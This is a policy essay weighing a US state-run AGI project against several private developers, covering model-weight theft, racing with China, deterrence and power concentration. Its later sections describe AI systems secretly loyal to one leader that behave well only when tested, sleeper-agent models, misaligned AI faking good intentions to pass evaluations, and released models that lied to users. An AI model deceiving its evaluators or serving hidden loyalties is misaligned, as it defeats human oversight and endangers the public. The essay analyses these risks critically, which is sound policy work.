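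Aschenbrenner is right that rule-making is slow, but a law can also give an official the power to stop a training run at once. The directive of June 2026 took two Anthropic models away from every customer without any merger. Anthropic's delay of its next model shows that a company can sometimes wait despite competition. Merging the developers would end the race between them whether or not the government was competent, but so would a binding limit on all of them, if Congress could pass one.

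### Theft of model weights

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project, because a company cannot stop a foreign state from stealing its weights if the state makes this a top priority. While at OpenAI, he criticised the company's security in an internal memo, and OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. Most of the evidence for his view comes from Harris and Harris. A former OpenAI researcher told them about one flaw that exposed the weights of the company's most valuable model and another that would have let any employee copy weights from its servers unnoticed. He said both went unfixed for months. In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a $2 billion data centre with former special forces soldiers. One special forces operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security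 thought the data centre would then take at least six months to reopen.

A thief may not need the weights. Researchers told Harris and Harris that an expert could explain some discoveries to another expert in ten minutes, and that one such discovery might make training ten times cheaper. Harris and Harris conclude that the United States has no real lead over China until the companies are secure. SL5, the top level on a common scale of AI security, is for systems that can withstand priority operations by the most capable states. One expert estimated that the companies would need at least a year and a half to reach even the level below it, and SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings.

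Almost none of this can be checked. The interviewees are anonymous, long passages are blacked out, and many of the sources have spent their careers looking for threats. Evidence that has emerged since is consistent with these claims but does not prove them. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness* (2024) records Aschenbrenner's prediction that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. There is still no public proof that they did. In December the podcast host Wiblin said in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it was "entirely possible" that China was stealing weights. In October the FBI charged an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, with hiding a recording device in a conference room that the company's executives used. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The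 AI Race* reports that Clayton mentioned the case when discussing espionage but did not call it state-sponsored.

If the companies are as exposed as Harris and Harris believe, they would need a great deal of government help, but not necessarily a government project. Harris and Harris themselves want intelligence agencies to share warnings with the companies and test their defences whether or not a project goes ahead. Wiblin suggests a law requiring companies to secure their weights against theft before they train more powerful models, and thinks popular measures of this kind might get 70 or more votes in the Senate. Such a law would also stop good security from putting a company at a commercial disadvantage, since its rivals would face the same delays.

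A state project would also have many of the same weaknesses. It would use the same Chinese electrical parts and the same chips from Taiwan, and it would consume too much power to hide. Government vetting is slow and misses useful information, so Harris and Harris would rather use private background checks. Military secrecy has failed before. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb while the Army was guarding the project. Security is still the best of the four arguments for deep state involvement, because almost any American government could offer intelligence, legal powers and armed guards that no company has, but it does not show that the developers have to merge.

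### A public chain of command

Few people would let a chief executive command nuclear weapons, and Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence will be more powerful. He adds that the special boards meant to restrain AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for more than two centuries, and he would rather rely on them than on something new.

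But these institutions work partly because a president needs thousands of people to carry out orders. Aschenbrenner observes in a footnote that a chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup without help from the company's staff, because AI would be doing most of their work. A president whose AI could replace soldiers and officials could do the same, so the footnote counts against his argument. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee who happened to oversee the project might end up with more power than any leader in history. The research group Forethought has made power concentration a central objection to having a single project.

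Their remedy is to build new checks early. Separate leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI would all have to approve major decisions. Overseers would talk to the researchers directly rather than through managers, and someone would have the authority to halt the work. Any government can put the project under an elected leader, but only a cautious one would also appoint officials who could stop it, and it would have to do so before the AI was powerful enough to make them easy to ignore.

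### Who would spend the lead

A merged project would need to stay ahead of only China, rather than other American companies as well. A longer lead would give researchers more time, which they could use to reduce the risk of people losing control of a superintelligence. Harris and Harris asked 12 current or former researchers at frontier developers how likely this loss of control was, and typical answers ran from 10 to 80 percent.

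A merger, however, does not oblige officials to use the time this way. Harris and Harris want the project to disrupt Chinese AI work from its first day, and the congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 was thinking about competition with China. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Even if the analogy is sound, it gives advocates little reassurance on this point, since the Manhattan Project did not slow down once the Americans knew that Germany had no bomb.

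Using the lead well also takes competence. Aschenbrenner was not confident that a government project would have it, only that start-ups would do worse. Harris and Harris consulted energy, defence and security specialists, some of them in government, and most did not think the government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government's role to general supervision and close monitoring of security, control and the chain of command, and would probably give that role to the Department of Energy. Private companies would still do much of the building, so the proposal is fairly close to strict regulation with government-provided security.

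The government of December 2026 is less cautious than it is competent. Wiblin describes Trump as strongly against slowing frontier AI or any binding regulation of AI, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. An advocate might turn to a state project because legislation looks blocked, but Trump would then decide how fast the project went. He might become more careful once he was responsible for the risks. If he did not, a merger would make matters worse in one respect, because no separate company would be left to delay a model as Anthropic did in November.

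## Whether a state project would speed up the race with China

A public American programme to build AGI might persuade Chinese leaders to start one of their own, or to steal from the American one or sabotage it. The American lead could then shrink, and American officials might find it harder to use what remained of it to work on safety. People who want to merge the American developers often treat China's speed as fixed, and so assume that any time the United States saves adds to its lead.

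### The commission's recommendation

The most official call for such a programme came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024 asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, the commission also wanted the Pentagon to support the project. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a post on a web forum, quotes a request for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The commission apparently expected companies to do much of the work, as Aschenbrenner had five months earlier.

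Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission's 793-page report contains no evidence for this and mentions AGI only where it recommends building it. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's judgement that the two countries were "neck and neck", but that sentence covered critical technologies in general. The report also refers to ChatGPT-3, which never existed, and describes OpenAI as a model. These mistakes suggest that nobody with technical knowledge checked the text, though they have no bearing on China's plans.

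Critics pointed instead to China's 2017 national AI plan, which aims for world leadership by 2030. But its target for the size of the industry, 1 trillion yuan, is only a little above ordinary market forecasts, and the plan also calls for AI laws and ethical rules. It looks like industrial policy and shows no sign of a crash programme to build superintelligence. Defenders of the commission replied, correctly, that a plan from 2017 cannot show what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. Still, a commission whose job is to study China would presumably have published any good evidence of a race that was not secret.

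A mistaken belief about a rival can start a build-up. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large expansion of the American arsenal. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

### How a call could make China go faster

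In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that a state races if it shapes its AI policy mainly to get AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but point out that the rival's decision depends partly on what the first state does.

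*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines how China might reason, starting from two assumptions that supporters of a race already make: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. A weapon that decisive would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so Chinese officials would have to consider that an American project might leave them unable to retaliate against an attack. They could fear this without thinking Americans especially hostile, although Aschenbrenner has written that those with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those without it.

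China could respond by building faster, by stealing the results, or by attacking the data centres with hackers or conventional weapons. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Better security would make it harder for China to keep pace by spying, which would give it more reason to attack. Putting everything on one guarded site would also give an attacker a single target.

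Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could escape the danger of a Chinese attack, and doubt all of them. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely given the electricity and construction it would need. Or China might hold off because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down.

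A public commitment to a race also makes it harder to pause at home. Once Congress has funded a programme to beat China, an official who wants to wait three months for better safety tests has to justify giving China three months to gain ground.

### The arithmetic of the lead

The effect of a state project on the American lead depends heavily on China's response. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies need 24 months to build superintelligence and China needs 30, a lead of 6 months. Pooling the companies' chips and staff cuts the American time by a sixth, to 20 months. If China carries on as before, the lead grows to 10 months. If China also cuts its time by a sixth, to 25 months, the lead falls to 5 months. The table adds theft of model weights, assumed to save China 3 months.

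| Illustrative case | US finishes (month) | China finishes (month) | Lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private developers, no theft | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Private developers, theft | 24 | 27 | 3 |
| Pooled project, no Chinese response | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Pooled project, China speeds up by the same proportion | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| The same, with theft | 20 | 22 | 2 |

China could cancel the gain with a smaller percentage speed-up than the American one. Because it starts from a longer timeline, cutting 4 months, or about 13 percent, would bring the American lead back to 6 months.

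Security can reverse the result. A state project that stops all theft keeps a lead of 5 months even if China responds in full, while private companies whose weights are stolen keep a lead of only 3. Someone who believes Harris and Harris about company security could therefore expect a strong Chinese response and still favour pooling.

A country that uses its whole lead for caution reaches superintelligence at the same time as its rival. With private developers and no theft, that is month 30. It is also month 30 with a pooled project and no Chinese response, but safety researchers would have 10 months rather than 6 to work with a system close to superintelligence. If China speeds up, they have to finish by month 25. **In this example, pooling adds no time overall and can only shift more of the available time to the final stage.** If the president forbids any pause, superintelligence arrives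 at month 20, however large the lead is.

So the argument for a larger lead depends on late months being worth more than early ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they give two good reasons why this might be true. Researchers learn more about dangerous systems by studying models close to them in ability, and capable models can do some of the safety research.

Even so, American leaders have so far treated a lead as a reason to keep going. In September 2026, Trump said the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Forethought thinks the overall effect of a single project on racing is unclear.

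### Deterrence by sabotage

China might also try to stop an American project rather than catch up with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals will sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI. If that state lost control of its superintelligence, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, its rivals would be at its mercy. Rivals could secretly spoil the state's training runs, hack its data centres or, in the extreme, bomb them. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, and that fear of sabotage could deter each of them from making such a bid.

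To keep such a standoff stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. They expect an American Manhattan Project for AI to end in severe escalation. They still want the state to do a great deal, including making AI chips domestically, tracking where chips go and protecting model weights from terrorists.

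*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could help turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war. It cites David Abecassis and Michael Mazarr for different views of MAIM. Abecassis asks what would have to change before MAIM met the conditions for deterrence. One difficulty is that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for a visible attack, while MAIM requires a government to strike first, against a project whose progress it has to guess. A better training method might bring superintelligence much closer without any change that satellites could detect. A strike might also delay the project by only a few months, at the risk of a war.

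Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not go ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so the precedent supports their critics at least as much as it supports them. No one has publicly shown that China sabotaged an American training run, although American companies have been open about their aims for years. Chinese officials may not regard a company's project as a bid for dominance by the American state, but they would find that distinction hard to make if the Pentagon were paying for it.

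### Whether both countries could hold back

Supporters of racing usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version, each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. A country that races alone gets 4, and the one that held back gets nothing. Each country gets more points by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, and both do worse than if they had held back.

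Katzke and Futerman use different payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They give winning a low payoff because the winner may have to fight a war first, may lose control of its superintelligence, and may lose its democracy to whoever commands that system. They call this a trust dilemma because each country would rather hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

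Restraint does not require much trust. If *q* is the chance that China holds back, restraint is worth 10*q* to the United States and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Restraint is better whenever *q* is above one in nine, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect. But this result depends mostly on the 2, the value of racing while China holds back. If that value is 9, *q* has to be above one half, and if it is above 10, the prisoner's dilemma returns. Officials who trust their engineers to control superintelligence and doubt that China would attack might well choose a number that high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

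Inspections are a further problem, because governments often reject arms control that would expose too many of their other secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case than most, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and no economy depends on it yet. They admit this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. Companies also train ordinary commercial models in very large data centres, so inspectors would still have to work out what each data centre is for. A separate state project might be easier to recognise, and therefore easier to limit by treaty, than the same work inside a company.

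### An Apollo programme instead

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, call for a large national programme without the Manhattan Project's secrecy and military command. Their model is the Apollo programme, which was public and under civilian control. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of national income a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion a year today. An AGI version would fund safety research, electricity, training and uses of AI in schools and hospitals, along with diplomacy to avoid a dangerous escalation with China.

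They reject the idea that AGI is a wonder weapon that a country only has to build in order to win, and expect the country that uses it most widely to benefit most. They also doubt that the United States would beat China in a contest of giant construction projects. China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

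An open programme has a real advantage over a secret one because it would leave Chinese officials less to guess about. But Apollo was itself a race against the Soviet Union, and its rockets and guidance systems had military uses. Chessen and Martell present their programme as a way to secure American AI dominance, so its civilian management may not reassure Chinese officials much.

### What China has said and done

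The United States has not started a state AGI project, so the available evidence on how China would respond to one concerns milder American moves. China's private intentions are mostly unknown. In July 2024 the Communist Party published a document that Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, took as the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the party's top leaders. That November, a few days before the commission reported, Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in Lima and reportedly called for more dialogue and cooperation.

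China's response to American export controls is easier to see. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they may buy under licence, because China was building its own supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports his view that Chinese chips are probably many years behind. This fits the idea that China responds to pressure by investing at home. But China wanted its own chip industry anyway, and making chips is a less drastic step than starting a crash programme for AGI.

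During Xi's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government writes "AI". In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither passage limits what a country may build.

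The incident channel could still prevent a misunderstanding. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests one country might warn the other when an AI agent breaks into computers there. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report such incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations allow, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up.

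Bessent said in November that he also expected the countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi asked for AI to remain under human control.

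The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would have "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but by late November neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also said he wanted moderate safety rules with China and that "whoever wins SI wins".

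Xi's requests are consistent with fear of a race, but also with being behind and wanting the other side to slow down, which is how Trump interpreted them in September. An offer to let inspectors check compliance with limits on training would help show which motive is more likely, but neither government has announced one.

### Calling for a project and having one

Even a failed campaign for a state project can lead China to speed up. In the example above, suppose China responds to the campaign by cutting its time to 25 months, but Congress never funds the project. American companies still need 24 months, so their lead falls from 6 months to 1. In the earlier notation, this harm belongs in *c*, the cost of the work, because it occurs even when Δ*p* is zero.

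Most advocates would probably do little to speed up the race by calling for a state project. Nobody has shown that the commission's call in 2024 set off a Chinese crash programme, and a safety group's memo adds little to what Beijing hears from the president. The risk is greater when the person making the call is more senior, and it also depends on the wording. Calling for "racing to and acquiring" AGI declares a contest, while offering to stop if China accepts inspections gives Chinese officials a reason to wait.

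An actual project, with money, buildings and the state's authority behind it, would give China much stronger reasons to react. It could also make a deal easier, because a government that directs all the leading developers can order them to stop and let inspectors in. Without that control, it may first have to pass a law or get the companies' consent. But Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" to China.

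## The case for opposing a single state project

Even if a state project lengthened the American lead without provoking China, its leaders might use it to seize power at home, or they might lose control of the AI they build. Safety advocates who oppose a state project fear at least one of these outcomes, and they doubt that the current government has the motives or the skills to avoid them.

### One project or several

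Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several private ones. Its authors revised it in March 2025 but still call it a rough research note. By "western" they mostly mean American, since most of Google DeepMind's data centres are in the United States. They define centralizing as merging all the developers or shutting down all but the leader. In the comments on the forum version, they explain that only one organisation would then do pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. A law requiring companies to ask permission before each large training run would not count as centralizing.

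A single project would reduce racing between American companies, although teams inside it might still compete. Forethought expects less benefit from this than supporters do, because regulation could restrain separate companies too, and because competition can improve safety. Competing companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to look more responsible, and may sell more if customers can tell their models are safe. Later events weakened the last point. A commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* noted that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the commenter, switched to them because they were more capable. Someone replied that they agreed, but doubted that a typical government project would do much better.

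Forethought finds it unclear how a single state project would affect the race with China, for much the same reasons as in the previous section's arithmetic. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing research ideas could also slow the United States, and China might blockade Taiwan.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and the government's help in defending them, so security looks like a clearer advantage. But it would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready, and it might employ more people than all the companies it replaced. Three companies with 100 employees each have 300 people a spy could recruit, while a well-funded national project might have 1,000.

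Critics on the forum replied that when there are several companies, a thief only has to break into the weakest. One of them supposed that an attack on a single project would succeed half the time, and an attack on each of three companies a third of the time, because the thief would have to divide his effort. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent. To make three companies as safe as one project, the government would have to cut the chance for each to about 21 percent. The critic made these figures up, and the calculation assumes that the attacks are independent, but it shows how much depends on whether the government can protect several companies well. Someone replying on Forethought's side expected that it could bring between two and five projects up to SL4, the second-highest security level, and perhaps to SL5.

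Forethought's firmest conclusion is that the effect of centralizing is very unclear and that nobody should feel confident it would be good. It tentatively guesses that centralizing would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The authors admit that they could easily be wrong, for example if nobody can secure several companies, if Congress fails to regulate them, if China responds only weakly, or if someone designs a single project with checks that hold. They also put the risk from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and a reader who puts it much higher might reach the opposite conclusion.

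Forethought thinks that *M* − *S*, as defined in the first section, is probably positive but could well be negative. A campaign against a state project would therefore have modest expected value at best, and Forethought does not recommend one. It would rather fund work that helps in either case, such as better security and tests for hidden loyalties in AI systems. It expects the gap between a good and a bad single project to be much larger than the gap between one project and several. But both a single project and several projects need a competent government to go well. Someone who opposes a state project because officials would run it badly should also expect them to regulate companies badly.

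### How one project concentrates power

Suppose three companies have models of similar ability, and one of them secretly trains its model to give advice that favours its own executives. Engineers at the other two have the skill to discover this and a commercial reason to publish it. If the government merges the three companies into a single project, those engineers will work for the project. Outsiders could still test the project's models, but they would have weaker AI and know less about how the project trained them. There would also be no competitor that could win customers from the project by proving that its own models serve the public.

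Competition also gives outsiders access to advanced AI. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses business to one that sells a similar model, so newspapers, small firms and opposition parties can buy something close to the best. A single project could hold its models back for years without losing customers to a rival. A critic on the forum objected that people could wait a few more years for the benefits of AI. Forethought's side replied that it was worried about the project and its political masters being able to plan, persuade and invent far better during those years than anyone who might want to restrain them, rather than about the wait itself.

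A merger would also bring AI development closer to the president. Forethought expects officials to work closely with AI developers however many there are, but a president has limited time, and a single project could get much more of it than any one of several companies. The project would gain the government's money, intelligence and legal powers, and the government would no longer face a supplier that could refuse its requests, as Anthropic did in its contract dispute with the Pentagon.

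Officials could reduce all three effects by letting companies sell access to the project's models and by limiting what the project may do. Forethought doubts that these measures would last, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company shares its models because it would lose money otherwise, but a state project's leaders could stop sharing by changing the policy. Forethought had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

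Centralizing would spread power more evenly in one unusual case. If private companies would otherwise put the United States so far ahead that it could dominate the world, a slow state project might leave China strong enough to prevent that. Forethought gives this possibility little weight, and few American officials would want to give it as a reason for a merger.

### Routes to a seizure of power

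More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. Coups are rare in established democracies, mainly because soldiers there will not take part. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines what happens when leaders no longer need soldiers. It assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and robots that can do a soldier's work.

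The hardest route to detect uses hidden loyalties, which make an AI system appear to serve an institution while it works for someone else. In this scenario, the head of an AI project replaces most of the engineers with AI systems that obey him. He has these systems train the next generation to be secretly loyal to him, and that generation trains the one after it. Eventually the armed forces buy robots that run the project's software. The robots are ready to follow his orders, but they pass every safety test because they can tell when to behave well.

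Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. So far the deception is crude and easy to find, and building it into a leading model would take enough work that colleagues would probably notice. The danger grows when AI systems do that work and few people are there to see it.

The coup report describes several routes. It does not rank them by how much easier a single project would make each one, but its account of the effects of centralization supports the estimates in the last column.

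| Route | How it works | Effect of a single project |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military robots obey one leader even when the order is illegal | Small, because it depends mostly on rules that the armed forces write |
| Hidden loyalties | Military AI secretly obeys someone outside the chain of command | Large, because no outside developer could test the systems properly or supply others to watch them |
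| Hacking | Someone with far better hacking tools disables or takes over military robots | Large, because systems from one supplier share flaws and few people have the best tools |
| Secret build-up of weapons | AI and robots design and make weapons, with no workers to report it | Moderate, because a company with a large enough lead could do the same |
| Takeover by political means | A leader uses AI to win elections, prosecute opponents and find legal loopholes | Large if the leader's side alone has the best AI |

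No one has staged a coup with AI of this kind. These scenarios depend on abilities far beyond those of the models available in 2025, and most also depend on armies or ministries having replaced a large share of their staff with AI. Forethought also thinks the danger would be serious if several companies were developing the AI. It advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks", which would allow a state project if the race or the theft of model weights became bad enough.

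A commenter on a forum version of the report *AI-enabled coups* links the danger of a coup to the danger of losing control of AI. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with weapons and cannot easily have people check on it. If the AI is misaligned, that person has removed the main obstacles to the AI taking power for itself.

### Losing control of what the project builds

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, oppose a state project mainly because they expect it to build AI it cannot control. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects human extinction by default if anyone builds superintelligence soon. They think the US government is likely to start a national project anyway.

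They expect the project to use AI systems as AI researchers, so that each generation quickly builds a better one. Its staff would not understand how these systems work, and an advanced system could fake good intentions well enough to pass their tests. Finding and fixing such problems takes time, so a racing project, whether state or private, would solve only the easiest ones and might not know that others existed.

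Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures against four dangers. They rate a national project high on loss of control, war between great powers, and lock-in, where the world becomes stuck with something like a permanent dictatorship. They rate it low on misuse by terrorists and others, because one guarded project can keep dangerous models away from them. They also rate private development with little regulation high on loss of control. They consider it worse than a national project on misuse but better on war and lock-in, which they both rate as medium.

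So their assessment gives no reason to think companies would control superintelligence better than a government would. They prefer an international halt to dangerous AI development, and rate that future low on everything except lock-in, where it is medium. They admit that a national project could make a halt easier, since fewer developers would have to stop and the project could turn to building the technology to enforce one. Someone who shares their view might still oppose a state project because it would make war or dictatorship more likely, or because a government that has staked its prestige on winning a race would find it hard to call for a halt.

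They also list seven ways a national project could fail, from losing its lead to its own leaders seizing power. Any of them would keep the project from reaching its goals. As an illustration, if it had an independent 90 percent chance of avoiding each failure, it would avoid all seven less than half the time. Not every failure would be a catastrophe. For example, the project might find that current methods cannot produce human-level AI, which would be expensive but harmless.

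A critic in the *Should there be just one western AGI project?* discussion used the same fear of misaligned AI to argue for fewer projects. Each developer that builds AGI takes a separate risk, and one disaster could ruin everyone. If each project has an independent 5 percent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 14 percent with three projects and about 26 percent with six.

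Forethought's side answered that more projects also means more attempts at a solution. One careful company could find a way to align AI and share it, or produce evidence of danger that persuades the others to slow down. The critic doubted that companies would give away such valuable secrets. Someone on Forethought's side later replied that they had become more worried about racing, but that two projects were probably better than either one or six. Anyone who accepts this would oppose merging all the projects into one but might welcome having fewer of them.

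### The government's present motives and skills

Safety advocates were making this objection on web forums long before the events of 2026. In one discussion, a participant argued that the US government knew and cared much less about existential risk than the leading AI companies did. The government also spent about $6 trillion a year, compared with $0.2 trillion for Google's parent company, so it could spend far more on a race. The participant thought that most people worried about extinction would oppose nationalization at that time, but that the balance could change as Google's research budget grew and more specialists in AI risk joined the government. The person who had proposed nationalization replied that officials were ignorant of the risk rather than indifferent to it, and that a government agency would hire many of the companies' worried employees.

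After Trump won the 2024 election, the objection focused more on who would be in charge. A commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* gave up drafting a similar essay after concluding that Trump would choose a leader for the project who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them. The Pentagon's threat in early 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic gives this worry some support. According to Cassel, the threat was meant to make the company accept the government's terms for military contracts, which suggests that officials would use control of a developer to get what the armed forces want from it. The June export-control directive is evidence against this, since officials cited a security concern.

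The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that the government has the skills to develop frontier AI. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises his argument that private companies built the strongest models, governments have usually failed to scale up advanced software, and nationalization would hand the lead to competitors. Cowen wants faster development, so a safety advocate who wants more time could welcome the same prediction. In the forum discussion, one commenter called the likely slowdown the most important consideration and gave the example of nuclear fusion, where funding went for decades to ever larger versions of one type of reactor, the tokamak, and progress became very slow. Others replied that fusion had needed better magnets and electronics, so the difficulty of the technology may have led to the centralized programme, rather than centralization causing the slow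 progress.

Someone replying on Forethought's side thought it reasonable to want a slower project, but did not favour using bureaucracy to slow it. They argued that bureaucracy lowers competence across the board, and that reducing the risks of AI will take competent choices about what to work on first. This seems right, since an agency that cannot hire good engineers will also struggle to find out whether its model is deceptive. Bureaucracy in the project would also not slow China down.

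### Power may concentrate in companies anyway

A commenter on *AI centralization and the one ring*, a forum post about the dangers of concentrated AI power, thinks "winner takes all" is the natural result of a race to superintelligence. If so, opposing the state project could only change whether the president or a company's chief executive controls the monopoly.

Forethought's coup report gives several reasons why power over AI could concentrate in one company and its chief executive. Training costs are rising so fast that few companies can pay them, while serving an extra customer costs little, which tends to produce monopolies. A company whose AI takes over its research could pull far ahead of its rivals within months. Its chief executive could then demand unrestricted access to the best models, and fewer employees would be there to object.

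In an earlier comparison of one project with several, Forethought argues that high costs lead to fewer developers but not necessarily to one. If a training run costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly. To stop the leading developer from getting too far ahead, the government could require it to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. Barnett and Scher are less hopeful. They say it is unclear how having many developers would affect the distribution of power, because great economic inequality looks likely either way and a small group can still use methods such as extortion.

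The market has not yet produced a single winner, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still compete to build the most capable models. Even if one company did win, its chief executive would have to overcome or take over a government with an army, police and courts, while a president in charge of a state project would already command most of these. The possibility of a single winner therefore reduces the advantage of keeping several companies, but removes it only if one of them becomes strong enough to ignore the government.

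### Courts and voters

Aschenbrenner prefers public bodies because, unlike a chief executive, they have to answer to courts, legislatures and voters. This advantage may not survive in a single state project. A judge can stop an illegal programme only if someone brings it to court, and few outsiders would know what a secret project was doing. Legislators who wanted to investigate would need technical experts, most of whom would work for the project.

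Governments that live on oil revenue are often less accountable than those that depend on taxpayers, and Forethought warns that income from AI could weaken voters' influence in the same way. AI systems that replaced human officials would also never resign in protest or leak a document unless someone had designed them to.

Public accountability is possible without a single project. *The national security case for public AI*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes publicly owned cloud services and models, and utility-style rules that keep private companies competing and prevent abuses of power. Voters would then control some advanced AI directly, and private engineers could still examine what the government built. A critic of the paper asked what would stop companies from moving to countries without such rules. That is a fair question, but it applies to almost any strict regulation,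 and companies might also move abroad to avoid being merged into a single project.

### Stopping a reckless company

Suppose a company's tests suggest that its next model is deceiving the people who train it, and the chief executive decides to carry on. Someone outside the company needs the power to stop the training run. An advocate who has resisted every form of state control has helped to prevent anyone from having that power. *AI centralization and the one ring* is deliberately one-sided, but it concedes that decentralized development may make high safety standards harder to maintain and calls this a major worry.

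Someone who objects to a single project can still support strict regulation. Forethought suggests that several companies could keep building models but need a central body's approval to train any significantly more capable one. An official could then halt a reckless company without commanding its AI. The critic who worried about repeated risks thought that such strict rules already amounted to centralization. That is nearly true of accident risk, since one body would decide which risks anyone could take. But the rules would differ from a merger in their effect on the risk of a coup, because the approving body would have no models of its own and the companies could still test each other's.

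This answer depends on getting the rules passed, and Trump's opposition to binding regulation makes that unlikely in the near term. Until that changes, an advocate who helps block a state project leaves most decisions about dangerous training runs with company executives. The government could still issue another order like the June directive, but that directive restricted who could use two finished models and would not have stopped a company from training the next one.

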